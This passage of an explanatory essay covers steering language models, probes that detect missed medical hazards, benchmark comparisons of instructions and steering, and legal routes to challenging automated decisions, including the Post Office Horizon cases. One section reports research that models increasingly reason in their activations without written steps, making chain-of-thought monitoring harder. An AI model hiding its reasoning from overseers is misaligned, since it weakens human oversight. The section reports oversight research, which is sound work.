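Whether the answer changes depends on what the later layers do. Suppose they compute 0.6 times the first number minus 0.8 times the second, and the result determines whether the model recommends an ambulance. The result was −1.8 before steering, and it is still −1.8 afterwards (0.6 × 2.6 − 0.8 × 4.2). The probe's emergency signal is now much stronger, but the model gives the same advice. Steering has also raised the first number from 1 to 2.6, which unintentionally affects anything that depends on that number alone. Real models have thousands of activations and far more complicated later layers, but in them too, steering along a direction that detects something well can be a poor way to change it.

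### A test on missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether information from inside a model could correct its errors in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They used 400 short cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as an overdose, a dangerous drug interaction or a pregnancy emergency. A physician wrote half the cases, and the other half were real messages, stripped of identifying details, from a Medicaid health programme. Three physicians agreed on the correct labels.

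Qwen 2.5 7B had to say whether each message described a hazard and what to do about it. It detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. The researchers then trained probes to detect hazards from the model's activations. The best probe had a 98.2% chance of rating a random hazard above a random harmless case, and it classified about 96% of all cases correctly.

The researchers tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed hazards. In a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts, they overwrote the values of concepts linked to hazards. In Qwen, they set 20 hazard-related features to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. They also calculated the average difference between Qwen's activations for hazards it caught and hazards it missed, and added this direction at layer 22 in one experiment and at layer 23 in another.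 As controls, they altered randomly chosen concepts, features and directions.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
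| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones, and unexpectedly, switching the hazard concepts off gave the best result. Almost all of Steerling's concept values were close to zero, so the concept layer probably contributed little to its answers. Changing the features had no effect, perhaps because later layers compensated for the change. But this was a weak test of features in general, because the researchers had trained their own autoencoder on only these 400 cases, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token rather than a handful.

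Steering helped only with the average-difference direction at high strength, raising the number of hazards detected from 65 to at most 80 out of 144. These figures cover only hazards, so they don't show whether steering caused more false alarms about harmless messages.

### How much did the model know?

Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output. They subtract the 45% of hazards that the model's answers detected from the probe's score of 98.2%, but these figures measure different things. When both are measured by the share of cases classified correctly, the probe scores about 96% and the model's answers about 70%.

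Part of the remaining gap may come from how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed answers that recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. This also makes the correction rates hard to interpret, because about half of the errors steering was supposed to correct may not have been errors.

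The probe also had the advantage of learning from cases that physicians had labelled, whereas the model had to infer what they would count as a hazard. And since 132 of the 144 hazards were in physician-written cases, a classifier could have been right 80% of the time by labelling all of those cases hazards and all real messages harmless. A probe was about 96% accurate even at the first layer tested, before the model had done much processing. The probes may therefore have relied largely on the wording of the messages rather than on any conclusion the model had reached.

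Still, these objections mostly concern the size of the gap. With the better list of phrases, the model still missed 27% of the hazards, even though a simple classifier could separate hazards from harmless cases using the model's activations. What made the model raise an alarm also overlapped only partly with what distinguished a hazard. The direction that best separated caught hazards from missed ones had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the direction between hazards and harmless cases, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles, like the two in the invented example.

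### Comparing instructions with steering

A single medical test is limited evidence about steering in general. AxBench compared many methods for making a model include a given concept in its answers. Another AI model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, a type of average that is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

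Wu and colleagues compared ways of getting a model to include a given concept in its text. Instructing the model to include the concept scored 0.894 out of 2. The best steering method scored 0.543, sparse features 0.165 and steering along a probe's direction 0.098. Yet probes were among the better ways to detect a concept, with a 94% chance of ranking a text that contained it above one that did not. Wu and colleagues concluded that better detection does not directly lead to better steering.

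Jørgensen and Hansen think this understated how well features can steer a model, because many had poor labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually responds to any sport, turning it up may produce a paragraph about tennis. They made new labels using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. They looked for features whose activity matched a tag, and chose the best strength for each feature. With these changes, steering came close to the LoRA result from AxBench, though instructions still did better. Because they kept only the best-matched features, the result shows that some features steer well, but not how often such a feature exists for the behaviour somebody wants to change.

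The quality of the labels can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, then ranked the autoencoders by how interpretable their features were and by how well they steered. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.30. By the measure they used, this means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders would also steer better roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

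*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on more realistic tasks with three models. In one task, the model had to follow a rule, such as answering in lowercase or ending with a question. The researchers derived steering directions by comparing activations for 1,014 questions with and without the instruction. They then steered the model on new questions without the instruction, so only steering could make it follow the rule. Other tasks involved using software tools over several turns, judging whether an agent's next action was safe, and solving mathematics problems. The table gives the success rate with an instruction first, then with the best steering method.

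| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a rule about the answer | 95.6% / 39.3% | 90.9% / 28.0% | 89.9% / 34.0% |
| Using tools over several turns | 9.5% / 10.5% | 4.7% / 7.0% | 1.0% / 1.2% |
| Judging whether an action is safe | 46.9% / 48.3% | 51.1% / 46.1% | 48.9% / 51.1% |
| Solving mathematics problems | 79.3% / 84.3% | 52.1% / 51.8% | 47.9% / 51.1% |

The first row strongly confirms AxBench. Instructions could get a model to end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", but no steering method ever did. The other rows qualify this result, because steering did slightly better than instructions in most of them. It is harder to tell a model in words how to succeed at these tasks. Asking for better reasoning made two of the models worse at mathematics than they were with no intervention.

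The advantages are small, though. The tool task used 600 conversations per model, so Gemma's lead is seven successes to six. The table also shows the best of several steering methods for each task, chosen after the results were known, and no method was best on every task. Someone who had to choose a method in advance would probably do worse.

### What steering costs

Steering can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a written request into changes to a model's features. They had two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, answer 171 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in 14 styles, such as funny, concise or empathetic. Another AI model rated how well they adopted each style and how coherent their reasoning was.

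| Measure | 8B, instructed | 8B, steered | 70B, instructed | 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style adopted (out of 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 4.63 | 2.24 | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| Questions answered correctly | 66% | 46% | 87% | 73% |

Steering changed the style more than instructions did, but it also made the models give many more wrong answers. Instructions did not reduce accuracy from the 64% and 86% that the models scored without any request about style. The loss of accuracy from steering varied with the style. When Auto Steer made the smaller model "educational and accessible", its accuracy fell to about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. Some of these failures were answers too garbled to contain a choice.

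Steering did less damage to the larger model, and a gentler setting might have done less too. Auto Steer is only one tool, although Sprejer and colleagues expect similar methods to behave the same way. Even Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend steering with features, call it "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in real products.

### When internal findings have led to successful changes

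Other researchers have had more success with narrower targets, including several cases reviewed by Cai and colleagues. In 2026 Shan and Mueller switched off features associated with demographic bias, which reduced stereotypes in a model's answers while largely preserving its ability to recognise demographic groups. Luo and colleagues used coding agents' activations to detect harmful steps, then reduced the harm by intervening on a small set of directions. The SEAL method used steering to cut redundant reasoning and also made the answers more accurate.

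These results come from papers that introduced new methods, and Cai and colleagues warn that such papers often test only a few target behaviours. In a 2024 study, Durmus and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to reduce social bias in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by steering features. The effect varied greatly between features, some changes had unexpected side effects, and very strong steering made the text incoherent.

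Steering may work better when the desired change is the same for every text, as it roughly is when removing a stereotype or adding baseball. Better triage requires the model to raise the alarm for some patients and reassure others, but adding the same direction to every message would tend to push all the answers the same way. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. It fits the approach of Lee and colleagues, who in 2025 steered a model only when its activations matched a chosen pattern. The model then refused requests in certain categories and answered others as before.

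Developers can also use what they find inside a model to fix it without steering. For example, they could use photographs of huskies in snow to retrain the classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves. Basu and colleagues similarly suggest using probes to guide what developers change when retraining language models, but did not try it.

Steering can also help with observation. A feature's activity may match a topic only because of some quirk in the texts researchers used to label it. If turning up the "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right. Jørgensen and Hansen think this kind of check makes features useful in research even if prompts remain the better way to control a product.

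### Is it becoming harder to see what a model is doing?

Written reasoning has been informative partly because models needed it. A typical language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. The more of the problem it can solve in its activations alone, the less it has to write down.

In July 2025, researchers from several AI companies and institutes warned that developers might lose the ability to monitor models' chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this ability a unique but imperfect opportunity for safety and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

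The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, has measured changes in monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

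One of AISI's tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of other work. But a calculation of that size could include a lot that someone reading the model's output would want to know.

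*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, linked the ability to reason without written steps to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predicted text better after this stage also reasoned better without writing anything down, and some changes to the network's design had a similar effect. Developers want better prediction anyway, so ordinary progress may make reasoning less visible.

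A model's written reasoning is also better evidence if the model can't easily tailor it. OpenAI had earlier found that models have surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and that training after pretraining tended to reduce that control. The newer study found that control can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and with training on text written by other models. Wang, Low and colleagues describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In its own tests of Astra, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI already found the model's reasoning less revealing than that of earlier models.

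Developers can still learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as part of the usual way to catch an agent before it does harm. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on probes and features, which don't require a model to write anything. But these methods require access to the model's activations, which most users of commercial AI products don't have.

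### Detecting faults without correcting them

According to the reconstructed argument for seeing into a system, a person who wants to correct it must detect a fault and find something to change. The experiments on language models suggest that these are separate abilities. A user can get a model to answer in lowercase without seeing any of its activations, and researchers can detect a medical hazard in the activations without being able to make the model report it. Knowledge of a model's internals is therefore not enough to control it, and people can have considerable control without that knowledge.

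Seeing inside a model may still help people control it by showing them when to step in. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model as it is and using the probe to flag cases for human review. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 60 describe hazards, and a probe correctly classifies 96% of both the hazardous and the harmless messages. It would flag about 58 of the hazards and 38 harmless messages. A nurse could read those 96 messages instead of all 1,000 and miss only two or three hazards, whereas Qwen's answers alone would miss at least 16, even at the higher detection rate.

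AI systems usually lack this sort of failure signal, and using it doesn't require understanding why the model gives poor advice. The 96% is probably optimistic, because the real messages in the study contained only 12 hazards, too few to show how well the probe would work in a clinic. The clinic would also need doctors to label examples and recheck the probe whenever the model changed, since a probe trained on one model's activations may not work on another's. A probe trained to recognise overdoses and drug interactions could easily miss a kind of hazard that nobody had thought to label.

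## What does it take to challenge a decision made by an AI system?

The nurse who reads the flagged messages can overrule the system because the clinic has given her that job. A patient whose message the system wrongly treated as routine has no such position. She has to challenge the decision, and for that to work, several things have to be true:

1. she knows that a system played a part in the decision;
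2. she has grounds for objecting;
3. she has standing, meaning that the rules allow her to object;
4. someone has a duty to answer her;
5. that person has the power to change the result;
6. the answer comes while a change can still help her.

Information can supply the first two and help her find the right office and the deadline, but instructions for complaining don't help if nobody has to read the complaint. The last four depend on laws, contracts and institutions.

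A woman in Vienna, called CK in the court papers, had several of the things needed to challenge a decision and still made little progress. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The eventual judgment in her case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), describes what happened next.

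CK struggled to find grounds for challenging her credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. This gave her little to object to, even though she had lost the contract because of the assessment. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The city council, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, rejected her request because it thought the company had already done its duty, although the company had sent her nothing new. She went to another court, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice. That court's ruling, in February 2025, was about the explanation, so after more than five years CK still did not know whether she had a case against the score itself.

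### A counterfactual explanation of a loan decision

A counterfactual explanation of a decision describes what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Suppose that a lender calculates

score = 2 × income (in £10,000s) − 3 × missed payments

and approves a loan if the score is at least 5. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and two missed payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender turns her down. She would have passed with an income of £55,000 (11 − 6 = 5) or with only one missed payment (8 − 3 = 5).

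Computer scientists call the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision in this way "recourse". Counterfactuals are popular partly because a lender can produce them without publishing its model, and an applicant can understand them without any mathematics. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk recounts in *Beyond Transparency* that supporters also connect them with agency. Venkatasubramanian and Alfaro made a claim about strong agency in 2020 when they argued that people need recourse to make long-term plans, because a setback from an opaque bureaucracy can upset everything that depends on the decision.

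The applicant now knows how to comply with the lender's rule, but not whether missed payments should count so heavily. In this simple case, she can at least work out that one fewer missed payment would help her exactly as much as another £15,000 of income. To judge whether that is reasonable, she would need to know how often borrowers with different records fail to repay. She might also think that a payment missed during a hospital stay should count differently from others, which the formula can't settle.

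It also matters which counterfactual she gets. If the lender mentions only income, she may take a second job when she could have waited for an old missed payment to drop off her record. The lender may also raise the pass mark to 6 while she is working towards £55,000, in which case she will reach her target and still be one point short. She can plan around a counterfactual explanation only if the lender honours it for a reasonable time.

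### Why Pamuk thinks explanations can create dependence

Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual gives people more power to get what they want, but objects that it can also give the state more power over them. The recipient learns what to do but not the reasons for the decision, so she has to take the advice on authority. Whoever selects the counterfactuals also shapes her choices, and she can't tell whether they had her interests in mind.

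Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents what they must do to keep their child or get the child back, such as arriving on time for appointments, stopping drinking or moving house. Parents could refuse only in theory, and they might follow advice that made no sense to them to avoid losing their child. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh has described cases of "empowering subjection", in which people gain abilities by submitting to someone else's direction, but Pamuk replies that this "is still subjection".

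Human social workers set conditions for parents too, but Pamuk argues that an algorithm would be worse. Parents can question a social worker and argue their case in person, and a social worker's conditions are more likely to make intuitive sense. Pamuk adds that people who follow an algorithm's advice reinforce the patterns it relies on, which makes the algorithm look more accurate and makes it harder to reform. Whether parents can argue their case depends on how an agency organises its work, since it could combine an algorithm with a meeting where parents can contest the advice.

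The main alternative to counterfactuals is technical transparency, which means disclosing how a model is built and which inputs influenced its output. This would be easy for the loan formula, where income added 8 points and missed payments took away 6. For a complicated model, experts often build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, and use it to estimate how much each input contributed. But the surrogate may be a poor imitation, and building one requires judgments about what to leave out.

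Pamuk thinks this kind of disclosure gives the public too many technical details and not enough help in interpreting them. Citizens and officials then depend on experts, who often work for the company that built the system. These experts can choose what to emphasise, and their interests may differ from the public's. Pamuk still thinks transparency is useful, especially compared with total secrecy, but insufficient without some check on the experts.

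Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been unusually open about a tool that estimates the risk of maltreatment when someone reports a concern about a child. It published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still reached different conclusions. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Cheng and colleagues, however, found racial disparities in the tool's predictions and found that staff had reduced these disparities by distrusting its recommendations. According to Pamuk, county officials have never publicly justified the trade-offs in the tool's design to the families it affects most.

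### Explaining the whole system to the public

Pamuk's alternative is a "system-level justification", which should be intelligible to the public, normative and systemic. Normative means that officials defend their choices as right or fair instead of just describing them, and systemic means that they cover the whole arrangement, including the data, the staff who use the output and the effects on different groups. Officials would have to explain what the system is meant to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains or loses from it. If a public agency used the loan formula, it would have to explain why the pass mark was 5, how many reliable borrowers it turned away for each bad loan it avoided, and how this affected people on low incomes.

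The standards for judging these answers would come from politics as well as existing law. Pamuk borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In forensic accountability, someone assesses conduct against established norms, as a court does. In agent-centred accountability, an agent answers to the people it acts for, and they decide what to judge it by. Pamuk thinks the second kind suits governments that use machine learning, because these systems create new winners and losers, much as a new budget does. This part of the argument applies less directly to a private lender, which doesn't act on its applicants' behalf.

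Pamuk's strongest example is "Catch and Revoke", a visa policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool reviews foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and the government revokes the visas of students whose posts fit that description. A counterfactual explanation might list the phrases that a student should have deleted. Other students would then know what to stop saying, which would make the policy more effective at suppressing speech. A public justification would have to cover how the developers defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, and how many wrongful revocations they would accept.

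The other main example is the algorithm that set A-level grades in the UK in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It combined each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their students and earlier exam results, without using machine learning. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Those students would have learned from a counterfactual explanation that they needed a higher ranking, which they could no longer get. Pamuk argues that the public was helped instead by learning why this had happened. The government had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with previous years, and this choice had favoured some types of school over others. After protests, the government switched to teachers' grades, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant at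 the Department for Education resigned.

### In defence of individual explanations

A well-designed and publicly justified system can still be wrong about a particular person. Suppose one of the loan applicant's two missed payments belongs to another woman with the same name. When she learns that she would have passed with only one missed payment, she knows that this record decided the outcome. She checks it, finds the mistake and qualifies for the loan. A public debate about how much missed payments should count would not have helped her, even if everyone had agreed the weighting was fair.

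Individual explanations also don't create most of the power that worries Pamuk. The parents in the child protection example depend on the agency because it can take their child. If the agency refused to say what would change its decision, it would have just as much power over them, and they would have less chance of satisfying it. Pamuk is right that the choice of counterfactual can steer people, but the agency could reduce this problem by offering several and giving reasons for each.

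Explanations of individual decisions can also help people discover systemic faults. A single applicant may think her refusal was bad luck, but an adviser who sees 200 refusals may notice that most involve the same postcode. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions if they don't know the reasons for them. Even in the A-level case, individual information mattered more than Pamuk's account suggests. Students could compare their grades with what they had expected, which gave them a reason to ask how the algorithm worked, so we can't tell from this case how much of the protest was due to the government's explanation of the system.

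This defence works best when the complaint is about facts or how someone applied a rule. It is much weaker when the rule itself is the problem, as it may be for a student whose visa depends on her political posts. An accurate account of her case might only confirm that the government applied the policy correctly, so she needs a way to dispute the policy itself.

### What people would do with an explanation

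Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five computer science teachers what they would do with different kinds of information about an AI system. The doctors imagined using a system that recommended drug doses, and the teachers imagined using one that placed students in courses. Each participant looked at a realistic mock-up and talked through their decisions, in interviews averaging 72 minutes. The researchers sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action.

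Most of the actions were mental, such as comparing the recommendation with other knowledge or deciding whether to rely on it. The researchers counted 2,190 of these, compared with 200 uses of the system's own features and 270 actions outside it, such as ringing a pharmacist. They used a broad idea of action, which included one doctor's remark that they would trust the application more if they knew the variables, although greater trust can make people less likely to object.

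Information about how to get help or give feedback led to more outside actions than any other kind of information. People also wanted to know what would happen after they reported a problem, and how soon. One teacher would lose faith in a system if correcting an error took a semester, because the students needed their placements right away. A doctor wanted answers to medical questions within about 20 minutes. Another teacher, told that a system was 95% accurate, asked what happened to the other 5% and whether those people would know how to correct the mistake.

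These answers came from 14 professionals considering imaginary cases, so they can't show which explanations lead to successful challenges. The participants were also users of the systems, not the patients and students whose cases they decided. A doctor who disagrees with a recommended dose can prescribe another, while the patient may not even know there was a recommendation. Even with this much power, the participants asked strikingly often about procedures and deadlines.

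### The law in December 2026

European law gives people some rights to have a decision explained and to challenge it, but these rights depend on how much of the decision a machine made. The table summarises the main rules.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What a person can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | An explanation and, in most cases, human intervention, a chance to give her view and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
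| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | 5 February 2026 |

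Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must itself contain suitable safeguards.

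Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, and that its main purpose is to let people use their right to contest the decision. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Sending an algorithm or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

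The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, says it may be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The court therefore accepts one of the remedies that Pamuk criticises, though it shares Pamuk's doubts about raw technical disclosure.

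The judgment also limits companies' use of trade secrets to withhold an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as Austrian law did. This matters because an explanation may be false. The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet told CK did not match the facts, and CK could not check.

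Article 22 leaves a large gap because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Herbert, the personnel executive who rejected April on a biased AI tool's recommendation, formally made the decision himself. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice narrowed the gap by holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. But Article 22 may still not cover an employer who also seriously considers other evidence.

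Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 86*), a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation used the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list, in Annex III of the Act, includes many recruitment and credit-scoring systems. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. April could use it to learn what part the tool played in her rejection. But an explanation of her own case might not reveal that the tool was biased, and the article does not give her a right to have the decision reconsidered.

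Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that summer and postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems, including the duty in Article 14 to design them for human oversight. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, delays the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change. But the postponed provisions include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a company might argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until December 2027. A person seeking an explanation might answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that these were still under negotiation.

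Since the UK left the EU, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), with four new articles. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought them into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically in many more situations, though strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. But they must always tell people about significant automated decisions and let them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

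The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has described this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. People's protection therefore depends more on challenging decisions than it did before. The new rights do not apply if a person played a meaningful part in the decision, so much will depend on what counts as meaningful. The ICO's March draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), addresses that question, and the government can also settle it for particular kinds of decision through regulations.

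### From explanation to redress

Redress means putting a mistake right, for example by correcting a decision or compensating the person it harmed. Some media scholars argue that the law should require redress for AI systems, because people who can't contest a faulty result have only passive agency. They compare AI with a radio. Someone who bought a radio that didn't work could return it for a replacement or a refund without having to explain what was wrong with the circuits.

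Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot often has no way to challenge it. In a test by the software company Nabla, a medical chatbot told a mock patient who was struggling to breathe that she should stretch, and the company concluded that the software was unsuitable for patients. Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, might not help a real patient who received such advice, because the chatbot would not have made a decision about her. She would need somewhere to report the error, someone with a duty to correct it, and compensation if it had harmed her.

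The comparison with the radio is limited because both the buyer and the shop can hear that a radio is silent, whereas people often disagree about whether advice was bad or a loan refusal unfair. People with a right to redress would therefore still need evidence about what the system did, but the right would put some pressure on companies to keep that evidence and to fix faults that affect many people.

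### The Post Office Horizon cases

In 1999, the Post Office began to introduce Horizon, accounting software built by a Fujitsu subsidiary, in its British branches. Horizon was not AI. Programmers had written its rules, so nobody had to interpret a neural network to find out how it worked. But the sub-postmasters who ran the branches could not effectively dispute its records, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on those records.

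Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, gave evidence to the public inquiry. In 2004 Horizon began to show shortfalls that he couldn't explain, and he rang the helplines 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, so he represented himself. In January 2007 the judge ruled that the shortfalls were real, and Castleton became liable for legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

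Castleton knew which system had produced the figures and suspected it was wrong. He could complain to the helplines and defend himself in court, but the helpline staff did not solve the problem, and he lacked the evidence for a successful defence. Sub-postmasters could not see Fujitsu's internal records of Horizon's known faults.

The law made computer evidence even harder to challenge in criminal cases. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held much of the evidence against Horizon. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers asked for more of the system's data and asked the judge to stop the case because they had not received enough.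 The trial went ahead, and Misra was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for stealing £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, found that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that the system's data was always accurate. A right to an explanation would have helped sub-postmasters little, because the Post Office would probably have repeated the same false assurance. They needed someone independent to check whether it was true.

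The sub-postmasters finally succeeded in challenging Horizon by suing together. As a group, the 555 claimants could get a litigation funder to pay for lawyers and a computer expert, and their case brought Fujitsu's fault records before a court. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmasters' knowledge. The claimants had not needed to read the software's code themselves, but the ruling came almost 13 years after Castleton lost his case.

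## Who can redesign an AI system, and must they understand it?

The sub-postmasters proved in court that Horizon was unreliable, but they could not change it. Only Fujitsu could alter the software, and only the Post Office could decide how far to rely on Horizon's figures. People can redesign an AI system in several ways, some of which require very little knowledge of how the system works.

### Five ways to change a chatbot

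Suppose a housing association uses a chatbot to answer tenants' questions and rents the underlying language model from an AI company. The chatbot keeps wrongly telling tenants that they must pay for boiler repairs. Somebody could change its behaviour at any of five levels.

| Level | Who usually holds the power | What they need to know | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, such as which topics the chatbot covers | The tenant or the association | Which options exist and what they do | Until someone switches them back or the company removes them |
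| Standing instructions, which the model receives in every conversation | The association and the AI company | How to describe the right answer, and how the model tends to go wrong | As long as the text stays in place, though the model may not always follow it |
| Retraining on examples | The AI company, and any customers it allows to do so | What good answers look like, and how to test for side effects | As long as that version is in use |
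| The weights themselves | Whoever has a copy | Little to run the model, but a great deal to edit or steer it precisely | As long as the holder keeps the copy |
| Rules of deployment | Managers, regulators, courts and legislators | What the system does to people | Until someone changes the rule, even if a new model arrives |

One sentence in the standing instructions might correct the advice about boilers. The association could also require staff to answer every question about repairs, which would solve the problem without changing the model. The British government made a similar change in 2020, when it stopped using the A-level algorithm and accepted teachers' grades.

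Having more power over an AI system doesn't require more technical knowledge. A minister can withdraw an algorithm without knowing how it works, while an engineer who tries to edit a few of its weights may need years of training and achieve much less. But whoever makes the decision has to know that something is wrong. The association could also lose its power if the AI company replaces the model, because the instructions it tested may no longer have the same effect.

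### Does changing a program require its source code?

The free software movement has long argued that users need source code to understand and change conventional software. Source code is the text programmers write, which another program usually converts into instructions for the machine. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that users should have, including the freedom to study how a program works and change it "so it does your computing as you wish". It calls access to the source code a precondition for this freedom. Users must also be able to run their changed version, and the GNU Project considers the freedom an empty pretence if a device accepts the manufacturer's modifications but refuses the user's.

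A programmer can retrain a neural network without finding the part that produces the behavior she wants to change. Understanding makes more sense as a precondition for redesigning a conventional program, because she usually has to read the program to change it. To make accounting software round to the nearest penny, for example, she has to find the line that does the rounding.

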